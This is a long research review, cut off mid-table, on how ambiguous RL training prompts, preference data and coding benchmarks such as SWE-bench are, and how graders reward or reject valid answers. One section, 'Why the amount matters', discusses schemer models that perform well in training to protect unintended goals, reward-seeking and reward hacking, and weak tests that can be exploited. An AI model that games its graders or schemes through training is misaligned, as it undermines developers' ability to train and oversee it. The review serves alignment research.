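# How Much Ambiguity Reinforcement Learning Prompts and Preference Datasets Contain

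## What it means for a training task to be ambiguous, and why the amount matters

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks, score its answers, and adjust it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. Many of these tasks don't fully specify what a good answer looks like. For example, a user asks for a short summary without saying how short, or a coding task asks for a data file without saying whether it needs a header row. The grading still favors one option, so a model that chooses another loses reward even though its answer fits the instructions.

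A task is underspecified if its instructions leave open something that affects the grade. It is ambiguous if it also has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different answers. Estimates of how common ambiguous tasks are depend heavily on what people count as ambiguous and which tasks they can obtain.

### How a grade becomes training

A typical training step goes like this. The model writes several answers to one prompt. A grader, meaning whatever assigns the reward, scores each of them. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that prompt, then changes the model so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average ones less so. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, give the formula for a popular version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The update for answer *i* depends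 on

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

where r_i is the answer's reward, G is the number of answers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a prompt, and two pass and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing answer about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Learning therefore depends on the within-prompt reward variance, which is how much reward differs among several answers to the same prompt. A grader affects learning by accepting one good answer and rejecting another, but not by marking every answer down equally.

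Three kinds of grader are common. The simplest is a set of tests that a computer runs on the answer. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that work by typing commands into a computer. Each training environment consists of an isolated machine, some files and a verifier, which is the program that checks the work. An attempt earns 1 only if it passes every test, so otherwise good work can score 0 because one test checks for a detail the task didn't state.

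The second kind starts from human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the annotator preferred; nine answers give 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how graders would score an answer. It assigns each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers represents the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. The reward model then graded answers during reinforcement learning. The labels record which answer the annotator preferred but not why, so training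 raises that answer's score relative to the other's whether it was preferred for being right or for having nicer formatting.

The third kind is a language model applying a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where x is the prompt, y the answer, c_k a criterion, s the score on that criterion and w_k its weight. A rubric makes the grading easier to inspect, but criteria written in ordinary prose, such as "explains the risks clearly", can be ambiguous too. Scores can also depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judge models, and changing the judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores.

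### One sorting function, two correct answers

A user asks for a function that sorts customer records by signup date. Some customers signed up on the same day, and the user doesn't say which of them should come first. Answer A leaves tied records in their original order, while Answer B puts them in alphabetical order. The grading test compares the output line by line with a list the task's author prepared, which keeps tied records in their original order, so A earns 1 and B earns 0.

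An answer is correct if it meets the stated requirements and those any competent reader would infer. The request doesn't include a requirement to return every record the function receives, but a function that drops some is clearly wrong. A and B are both correct by this standard, so the test is at fault. It is overspecified, meaning that it rejects some correct solutions because it enforces a detail the task never stated. The author could fix this by adding the tie rule to the request or by letting the test accept tied records in any order.

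A test might instead check only whether the output has as many records as the input. A function that returns the list unsorted would pass. Such a test is a weak verifier, meaning a check that accepts wrong or incomplete solutions. This flaw can be exploited, and it has to be counted separately from ambiguity because a clear request can still have a weak check. In Gupta and Joshi's terms, the weak check produces false positives (wrong answers accepted) and the overspecified one produces false negatives (correct answers rejected). In their plainest example of a false negative, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject one of "1/2" and "0.5", even though they are equal.

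Suppose instead that the test accepts both orders, and a reward model adds some points for quality, giving A more because its code is shorter. A's extra points reflect taste, which is a grader's preference among correct answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which a grader rewards list comprehensions over for-loops, two ways of writing the same thing in Python. Shared taste is a preference that most graders in a pool have, as when nearly all of them like the shorter function. Individual taste differs between graders; for example, some want comments on every line and others find them clutter.

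A model can only learn to satisfy a preference it can predict. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction between random grading errors and systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format. A model in training can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. When the model cannot tell who is grading, individual taste acts much like random error. The model can still learn tastes that graders share, or a rule for ties that a test always enforces.

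The categories overlap. In the original sorting task, the request is ambiguous and the test is overspecified, but these are two descriptions of the same fault. Yao and colleagues, who audited training environments for defects, label an instruction ambiguous when a necessary detail is missing, two equally reasonable interpretations produce different outputs, and the verifier accepts only one. They use a separate label, mismatch, when the verifier checks something the instruction does not imply. The sorting task fits both labels, but their scheme allows only one verdict per environment. A count of ambiguous instructions may therefore be low only because the auditor recorded the same problem as a mismatch.

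### Missing information, several readings, many good answers

People use "ambiguous" in at least three senses. A prompt can lack information that anyone would need to answer it, it can have several distinct readings, or it can be open-ended, with one clear reading and many good answers.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, counted these separately in 3,580 queries from five language model benchmarks. They also counted subjective queries, whose answers depend on opinion or personal values.

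| Type of query | Example from Malaviya and colleagues | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete (missing information) | What is the best team in the league? | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous (several readings) | What is a transformer? | 1.87% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.69% |
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.17% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one query can have several labels. For example, the question about the best team is both incomplete and subjective. Depending on which meaning of "ambiguous" they chose, someone could report that under 2% of these queries are ambiguous or that more than three quarters are, a fortyfold difference. The numbers describe benchmark prompts, including 2,500 from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, rather than a training set, and GPT-4o, a language model, assigned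 the labels.

An open-ended task causes no trouble with the reward if the grader accepts every good answer, and Yao and colleagues exclude tasks that merely allow several routes to a solution. But a preference grader has to pick a winner even when both answers are good. A request for a summary of mRNA research is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify a length, which affects the grade if annotators consistently prefer three paragraphs to ten. The same prompt can therefore be harmless under one grader and underspecified under another, which is a good reason to be wary of any count based on prompts alone.

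### Agreement rate and kappa

One way to look for ambiguity and taste in human grading is to have two annotators label the same items and measure their agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues reported a rate of 72.6% among the contractors who labelled their training data, and cited 73% among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

These figures sound higher than they are, since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

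κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when annotators agree less often than chance. If two annotators choose between two equally popular answers, by chance they would both pick the first a quarter of the time and both pick the second a quarter of the time, so p_e is 0.50. If they agree on 73% of items, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, which is a bit less than half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

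Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when one label is much more common than the other. If two auditors each mark 90% of tasks as fine, they would agree on 82% of tasks by chance, so an agreement rate of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. This makes raw agreement rates from different kinds of study hard to compare.

Neither statistic measures ambiguity directly. Annotators disagree because they read the prompt differently, because their tastes differ, or because one of them was tired and missed an error. They can also agree and still misjudge what the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had not written the prompts, and so could infer an intention the user never had. They also told contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removes some of the most ambiguous prompts from a dataset before anyone measures agreement on it.

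### Why the amount matters

The amount of ambiguity bears on what training can select for. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) contrasts schemers, which perform well in training in order to protect or advance goals their developers did not intend, with models that directly pursue the goal the reward specifies. If the only way to earn reward is to do the task well, a capable model of either kind does it well, and the two might earn the same reward. In that case, rewards alone give no basis for favouring one over the other.

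That argument assumes an environment with no exploits, which can be defined strictly or loosely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a reward "ungameable" if raising the expected reward can never lower the expected value of what the designer wanted, and shows that this is a very strong condition. The argument needs only a weaker one, that the grader never rewards a wrong answer. An environment that meets this weaker condition can still contain the sorting task. A model that picks any sensible tie order might match the test half the time, while one that has learned how such tests usually work would match it every time and still return a correct function.

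Using that knowledge is a form of reward-seeking, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues distinguish it from reward hacking, because a model can reason about its grader and still behave well, or repeat a learned cheat without reasoning about the grader at all. Their definition includes models that pursue reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it covers a schemer that studies its grader.

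As an invented example, if one task in fifty depended on a detail that a model would otherwise guess correctly half the time, perfect knowledge of the grader would add one percentage point to the average pass rate. If one task in four did, it would add 12.5 points. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a hypothetical coding agent whose reward combines passed tests with a reward-model score. An agent that aims only to pass the correct tests gets less than the maximum reward, since it could also pass the mistaken ones and appeal to the reward model. It is an open question whether real training contains enough ambiguity for such an advantage to matter, and whether a model that simply tries to help would learn the same conventions anyway.

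### What outsiders can observe

The most direct evidence would be a random sample of the tasks that the leading laboratories train on and their graders, but nobody outside those laboratories has one. Yao and colleagues say that the principles behind the training environments of frontier terminal agents are largely undisclosed. Outsiders can examine open training sets, benchmarks built much like training tasks, and annotations that research teams have released.

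All of these could differ from the private pools, and it is hard to be sure in which direction. Laboratories have the resources to screen their tasks. Yao and colleagues started with 14,399 environments from an open collection called TMax and kept about 3,500 after removing those with apparent defects and those that a strong model could not solve. A company that filters as strictly would train on cleaner tasks than those in the public collections. But it may also train on harder and less standard work, where writing a complete specification or a fair test takes more effort. Benchmark makers choose tasks to compare models, so they may discard messy requests that a training set would keep.

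Access to the tasks would also not be enough to show how much their ambiguity matters, because its effect changes as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi note a similar problem with graders, since nearly all their published error rates come from a fixed set of answers, whereas the answers in training change as the model improves. A model that cannot yet write a working sort function fails the test however it handles ties. The tie rule starts to decide its reward only once the rest of the function works.

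## Labelling studies of chat prompts

The simplest way to look for ambiguity in chat prompts is to read a sample and note what each prompt leaves out. Several research teams have done this since 2024, usually using a language model. The share of prompts they flagged ranges from under 2% to over 75%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they counted, and some from which prompts they discarded beforehand and how well the model applied the labels.

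### Three samples

Malaviya and colleagues drew their 3,580 queries from Chatbot Arena and four smaller benchmarks: AlpacaEval (645), ExpertQA (300), KIWI (78) and MT-Bench (57). GPT-4o labelled 1.87% of the queries "ambiguous" and 18.27% "incomplete", meaning that they lack information essential to understanding the user's intent. The ambiguous share may be low partly because the instructions treated "incomplete" as a separate label.

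The team then made a much looser count by having GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether it would help to know more about the user or the user's wishes before answering. All three agreed that 1,881 of the queries, or 52.5%, needed more context. The instructions list "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" as a query that needs context, because whoever answers it doesn't know the user's background in biology or reason for asking.

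Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, sampled OpenAssistant, a public set of chatbot conversations. They kept English queries of at least three words, drew 600 at random, and had GPT-4 give each query one of three labels:

- **Critical:** an important factor is missing, and it is difficult to give a high-quality answer without it.
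- **Minor:** only less important factors are missing, and a high-quality answer is still possible.
- **Sufficient:** the query specifies all the important factors.

The paper labels more than 23% of the queries as critical (over 25% in its conclusion), and the other three quarters or so get one of the two milder labels. One query labelled critical is "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why."

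*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports higher figures than these. The study used GPT-4o to label 500 queries sampled from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o estimated that 123 of the queries have one valid answer, 288 have several, and 89 have infinitely many. It also judged that more than 75% of the queries were underspecified, meaning that no one could give a concrete answer without guessing the user's intent.

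Kirsten and colleagues label whether a query is underspecified separately from whether it has more than one valid answer, because a query with many valid answers can still be well specified. In their scheme, "Write a poem about AI" is well specified, although any number of poems would do. "Which continent is the most diverse?" has only a few possible answers but is underspecified because it never defines "diverse". About three quarters of the sample has more than one valid answer and about three quarters is underspecified, but these needn't be the same queries, so the totals show only that at least about half the sample has both properties.

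Sampling error can't explain much of the disagreement between the studies, because with 500 or 600 queries the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

### How the definition moves the number

A much larger WildChat sample helps separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the data. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort 37,426 queries by whether they allow one valid response or several. It labelled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. The other 2,539 were probably greetings, gibberish and questions about the chatbot itself, which GPT-4o also screened out.

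| What the labeller looked for | Study | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Several distinct readings | Malaviya and colleagues | 1.87% |
| Essential information missing | Malaviya and colleagues | 18.27% |
| Important factor missing, good answer difficult | Herlihy and colleagues | over 23% |
| More context would help (three models agree) | Malaviya and colleagues | 52.5% |
| Several valid responses | Jiang and colleagues | 69.7% |
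| Too little detail for a concrete answer | Kirsten and colleagues | over 75% |
| More than one valid answer | Kirsten and colleagues | 75.4% |
| Open-ended | Malaviya and colleagues | 76.17% |

Studies that counted similar things got similar results. The three counts of prompts with more than one good answer range from 70% to 76%, but they are not independent because GPT-4o produced all three. The two counts of prompts that lack something important are 18% and 23%.

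The share of prompts that Kirsten and colleagues call underspecified is as high as the counts of open-ended prompts, although it nominally measures missing detail. Their definition is broad enough to explain this. For example, they class "Why do people lie?" as underspecified because the answer could be psychological, social or philosophical. Most people would happily answer the question as it stands, and Herlihy and colleagues would probably label it minor or sufficient.

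Studies define even the basic terms differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user means, and underspecified if the problem is clear but the facts needed to solve it are missing. "What is a transformer?" would be ambiguous, and a medical question that omits the patient's age would be underspecified. Kirsten and colleagues use one label for both kinds of request.

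### One question under several schemes

Jiang and colleagues use a WildChat user's question, "What is a good secondhand market laptop for learning Python?", as an example of an open-ended request. The question gives a purpose but no budget, country or preferred size. The other labels in the table below are based on each study's written definitions, and a model applying those definitions might choose different labels.

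The table also includes a scheme from *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026), designed for factual questions. Under this scheme, a question is underspecified if nobody could settle on a single interpretation without more context. The scheme lists four causes: a missing component, a word or name that could refer to several things, an unclear perspective or level of detail, and an unclear standard or preference.

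| Scheme | Label for the laptop question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues, query type | Subjective and open-ended | "Good" is a matter of opinion, but the intent is clear |
| Malaviya and colleagues, context check | Needs more context | A budget would change the answer |
| Herlihy and colleagues | Minor, possibly critical | A useful answer is possible without a budget, though some would call the budget important |
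| Kirsten and colleagues | Several valid answers, underspecified | Many laptops would do, and the user's standard is unknown |
| Jiang and colleagues | Open-ended | Their published label |
| Huang and colleagues | Underspecified, unclear standard | "Good" has no stated criterion |

This question would therefore count towards the 52.5%, the 69.7% and all three figures above 75%, but not towards the 1.87% or the 18.27%. Whether it counts towards the 23% depends on how much the labeller thinks a budget matters.

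### Prompts removed before the count

The teams also discarded many prompts before labelling. Kirsten and colleagues kept only English, non-toxic queries of 15 to 100 characters that were sent to GPT-4 models and ended in a question mark. The length limit removes prompts that include a pasted document or a paragraph of background, so it probably raises the underspecified share. The effect of requiring a question mark is harder to judge, because this removes most commands, some of which are vague and others clear, such as a request in WildChat for a sentence whose last word is "apple".

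The OpenAssistant study excluded prompts shorter than three words, which probably lowered its count of ambiguous prompts. Herlihy and colleagues note that many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, and they suspect that novices leave more out of their prompts.

When GPT-4o classified each query for Jiang and colleagues, it also rewrote unclear or ambiguous ones. In an example from its instructions, "work commun" becomes "work communication". Anyone who measured ambiguity in the resulting dataset would therefore measure only what remained after this rewriting.

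### How far to trust the labels

These teams ran several partial checks of the model's labels, with mixed results. None of them compared the model's labels with human labels for missing information on a random sample of chat prompts.

Herlihy and colleagues tested their labeller on 1,200 artificial requests for films, gifts and house plants. They wrote each request from a template with up to four preferences, then hid some of the preferences. A request that revealed at most one preference counted as critical. GPT-4 gave the right label 61.7% of the time and found 28 of the 202 critical requests, including one of the 99 critical requests for films.

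Taken literally, this would mean that 23% is a huge undercount. But if the labeller made the same errors on OpenAssistant, the true critical share would be more than 95%, which isn't believable. The test's labels may be part of the problem. For example, a film request that gives only a genre is labelled critical, though most people could suggest a decent film in response. The paper lists human validation of the labeller as an important next step.

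Huang and colleagues had a better standard for testing their labeller, a small open model called Qwen3-4B. One of them, an expert in formal linguistics, had checked 150 questions by hand, and the model labelled 77% of these correctly. They then ran it on 3,824 questions from four question-answering benchmarks. The share it marked as underspecified ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 53.4% in FRAMES. If it mislabelled 23% of clear questions in every benchmark, it would flag 23% of a benchmark that had no underspecified questions, which is more than it flagged in TriviaQA. So its error rate must vary from one benchmark to another, and a single accuracy score can't be used to correct the totals.

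The model made one of its mistakes on a FRAMES question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a certain composer's father. It marked the question as underspecified because historical accounts differ on the cause of death, but the question itself is clear enough. A labeller that treats uncertain facts as unclear wording will overcount underspecified questions on any benchmark of obscure facts.

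Some evidence also suggests that models exaggerate how much context matters. Malaviya and colleagues had their three models write follow-up questions for the user, and kept only those that all three considered important. They then showed the questions for 154 queries to 251 people, who by majority vote considered about 76% of the questions important. This check covers only the follow-up questions, so it does not directly test the 18.27% or the 1.87%.

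The labels for open-endedness did better when people checked them. Jiang and colleagues recruited 86 people to review 100 queries that GPT-4o had marked as open-ended, with three people per query, and the majority agreed with the label for 89% of them. The check can't measure how many open-ended queries GPT-4o missed. People also disagreed widely about how open the queries were. For one query, one annotator estimated fewer than 3 reasonable answers, another 10 to 20, and the third more than 20. Kirsten and colleagues reported human validation for other tasks, such as identifying the person a text is about, but not for their WildChat labels.

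### What users add when they try again

Another approach is to see what users add later. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, and two of the authors compared the first and last versions by hand.

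In 176 of the 203 pairs (87%), the last version contained information that the first lacked. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a time period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as a format or a criterion for comparison. Some lacked more than one of these.

This evidence is in one way stronger than a label, because the user supplied the missing detail and nobody had to guess it. But the 87% doesn't estimate how common underspecified queries are, since people who are happy with an answer have no reason to reword the question. Some additions may also reflect things the researcher learned from the first answer and could hardly have asked for at the start.

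### Prompts in open training mixtures

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring ambiguity in the prompts that developers train on. It used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate the prompts in two open training sets, Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and SmolTalk, on a scale from very poor to excellent. Each set has roughly a million examples. The model rated more than 80% of the prompts good or excellent and about 10% poor or very poor, meaning that they lacked context or gave unclear instructions.

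This 10% isn't directly comparable with the 18% and 23% from chat prompts, because it comes from a general quality rating rather than a count of missing details, and a well-written prompt may still not mention length or format. Training prompts may well be cleaner than chat prompts, though, since both datasets were filtered for quality, language models wrote many of the prompts, and about half of Tulu consists of mathematics and coding.

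Tulu draws on both WildChat and OpenAssistant, so some of their vague questions may have ended up in training. SmolTalk differs in that about 70% of it consists of conversations with several turns. Djuhera and colleagues found that later turns tended to clear up an ambiguous opening message.

Both datasets are for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers supplied with the prompts. No grader has to choose between answers, so a vague prompt does less harm than it might in reinforcement learning. A developer choosing prompts for reinforcement learning could reasonably filter them more strictly, or deliberately keep open-ended requests to teach the model what people like.

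### From a missing detail to a different grade

Labelling studies show what chat prompts leave out, but not whether the model's answers fill those gaps in different ways or whether the grader prefers one way to another. An omission affects reinforcement learning only if both happen.

Models often fill in a missing detail the same way every time. Kirsten and colleagues gave ten models prompts about unnamed well-known people in six professions. They class these prompts as underspecified because the model has to pick the person. In ten attempts at the same prompt, the models averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles on a well-known physicist. A grader who disliked Hawking would mark all 100 down equally, so the model would learn nothing from the dislike.

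Jiang and colleagues found something similar for open-ended queries in general. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 queries and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses with similar meanings can still differ in length or layout, which a grader may well notice. The models had also finished training, and their responses may have varied more at earlier stages.

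Conversely, a prompt can pass as complete but leave open something the grader cares about. Wen and colleagues treated the queries in three research benchmarks as fully specified and then removed details. They found a stated preference about the answer that they could remove in only 27 of 500 ResearchQA queries, compared with 58 of 100 DeepResearch Bench queries. Most ResearchQA queries therefore don't indicate whether the user wants, say, a comparison or a particular format, so a grader who likes comparison tables can reward them on nearly any of these queries.

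Djuhera and colleagues found that, in single-turn examples, better-written prompts generally had higher-scoring responses. This compares different prompts, whereas the reinforcement learning update compares answers to the same prompt, so lower scores for vague prompts don't by themselves show how vagueness affects the update.

The share of prompts labelled underspecified can therefore be higher or lower than the share in which a missing detail changes the grade. Measuring the second share requires keeping the answers fixed, adding the missing detail and checking whether the grader's choice changes, as Malaviya and colleagues did for a small set of queries.

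## Audits of coding tasks built from real repositories

Missing details that affect the grade are easier to spot in coding tasks, because each task comes with the tests that grade it. An auditor can compare the request with the tests and look for requirements that appear only in the tests. Several teams have done this for SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, and for later collections built the same way. They found mismatches in roughly a seventh to a third of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks, and in a third or more of the tasks in one open training set.

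### From a bug report to a graded task

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer responds by proposing a change to the code, called a pull request, which often contains new tests as well as the fix. To make a task, a benchmark builder pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it and takes the code from before the fix. The model gets the issue text and the old code, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests.

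OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests that the model's edit, called a patch, has to pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. Tests in the second set pass both before and after that fix, and they help confirm that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

This method produces tasks with little effort, and researchers use it for training sets as well as benchmarks. Its weakness is that developers wrote the tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so they had little reason to allow for other fixes. They may also have settled details in discussions that the model never sees.

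In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pylint, a tool for checking Python code, ignores type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds) when it draws diagrams of a program. The user wants the diagram to show "a : String". The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many valid solutions fail with an import error as a result, since a model could produce the right diagrams but give its helper another name or not write one.

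In django-16667, the date-selection form in Django, a web framework, crashed when a request supplied an enormous year. The issue asks for the crash to stop but doesn't specify a return value, while the test requires the code to return exactly the string "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a fix could stop the crash but fail the test by returning the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates.

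The Django task is ambiguous because there are at least two sensible ways to handle an impossible date. The pylint request is clear about everything the user would notice, and the function's name matters only because the test imports it.

### Three engineers per task

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings on each measure and counted a 2 or 3 as severe. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear issues and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

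These shares depend heavily on keeping only the worst of the three ratings for each task. OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses the same annotations but keeps only tasks on which all three engineers agreed. After some cleaning, this left 61 tasks with unclear issues and 321 with unfair tests.

| Who objected | Unclear issue | Unfair tests |
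|---|---|---|
| At least one of three engineers | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| All three engineers | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The counts before cleaning imply that the engineers disagreed on clarity for about 35% of tasks and on test fairness for 42%. Estimates of how many SWE-bench issues are unclear can therefore vary tenfold depending on how they treat an objection from only one engineer.

Unanimous approval was sometimes unreliable too. The cleaning removed 148 tasks from the test-fairness labels, mainly because the engineers had approved tests that required an exact error message that wasn't in the issue.

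### Auditing the tasks that models fail

By February 2026 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** enforce details of the implementation, like the function name in pylint-4551.
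- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for functionality that the description doesn't mention.
- **Other problems (5.1%)** fit neither group.

One task with wide tests is sympy-18199, which involves a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original pull request fixed three problems with the function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

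The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are more common among those. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. This is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in this way and a model can pass an unfair test by guessing well.

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) examined all 500 tasks and found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 13.6% of them. The rate was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard systems had solved, and 5.7% among tasks that more than 100 had solved. The paper's definition of a mismatch is broader in some ways, because it includes buggy or incomplete pull requests, which made up 44.1% of the mismatched tasks.

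OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks include a written list of requirements and a description of any new functions, which should prevent problems like the one in pylint-4551. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two separate reviews then examined. In one, AI agents ran tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so both could have missed broken tasks.

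Both totals include tasks with weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions and are a separate problem from ambiguity. The AI-assisted review flagged weak tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers flagged them in 9.4%. Subtracting these tasks leaves about 23% and 25%, so most of the disagreement between the reviews was about weak tests. The subtraction is approximate because a task could have several faults.

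OpenAI also renamed its categories between the two audits, from "narrow tests" to "overly strict tests" and from "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts". The fault in sympy-18199 would therefore count as a problem with the tests under the old names and with the prompt under the new ones.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went further and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That share is a poor estimate of ambiguity, because the main problem in 247 of the 480 was the grading setup, such as a script that ran tests for the whole repository. They classed only 141 tasks (19% of the 731) as having tests that required behaviour, names or files the instructions didn't mention, and another 15 as having instructions that contradicted the tests. In one task with an unstated requirement, the instructions said to fall back on a folder's name, "Sample.app", but the test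 expected "Sample".

The team checked its rewritten instructions by giving them to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix. It kept a repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Passing is good evidence that the new instructions were sufficient, but it doesn't show that the old ones were inadequate. Of the 119 tasks repaired for unstated requirements, 94 came from a final review of the whole set rather than a confirmed complaint. Some of those repairs may have added details that most programmers would have got right without them.

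### Measuring overspecified tests across a whole benchmark

Aggarwal and Hu set out to measure only overspecified tests, using a scale they call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. The scale starts from a hypothetical question: if several competent developers who work in the repository each wrote a correct fix after reading the task, without seeing the tests or the original fix, would all of their fixes pass?

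Only reasonable fixes count. A developer must be able to arrive at the fix from the description, and it must handle closely related inputs as well as the reported case. The answer is a score from 1 to 4:

| Score | What the tests require | Example from the scoring instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost exactly what the description states | Clearing a queue leaves items behind; the test clears it and checks that it is empty |
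| 2 | Only what a careful reader would infer | Rounding 2.5 gives the wrong answer; the test also rounds −2.5 |
| 3 | One of several valid results | The user wants a clear error; the test demands exact wording |
| 4 | A particular way of writing the fix | Saving a name crashes; the test calls a private helper function instead of saving |

A task with a score of 3 or 4 is overspecified. One check that rejects a reasonable fix is enough for a score of 3, even if most developers would happen to do what the test expects.

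Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored every task from its description and tests, without access to the repository or the original fix. The final score was the lower of the two, so a task counted as overspecified only if both models scored it that way.

To test the method, Aggarwal and Hu assembled 344 tasks already known to be either overspecified or sound. The overspecified tasks were 112 that all three engineers who reviewed them for OpenAI had marked as having unfair tests, and 75 Pro tasks that another team had repaired because their tests were too narrow. The other 157 were Verified tasks that all three engineers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, with patches that differed from one another. They wrote the scoring instructions using 138 of the tasks and tested the instructions on the other 206.

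On these 206 tasks, the pair of models caught 89% of the overspecified ones (100 of 112) and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones (4 of 94). They caught 97% of the overspecified SWE-bench examples and 78% of the overspecified Pro examples. Requiring both models to agree reduced false flags, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks.

Across the full benchmarks, the pair flagged 117 of 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of 731 Pro tasks (35%). The Verified figure can be adjusted for the measured errors:

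true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives (0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043), or about 22%, so the two kinds of error almost cancel out. But the validation tasks were clear cases, and the models probably make more mistakes on borderline ones. Their kappa was 0.82 on the validation tasks but only 0.61 on all of Verified. Nobody has measured the false-flag rate on Pro, because no set of Pro tasks is known to be sound.

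The table below puts the audits on a common footing, as shares of all the tasks in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Source | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
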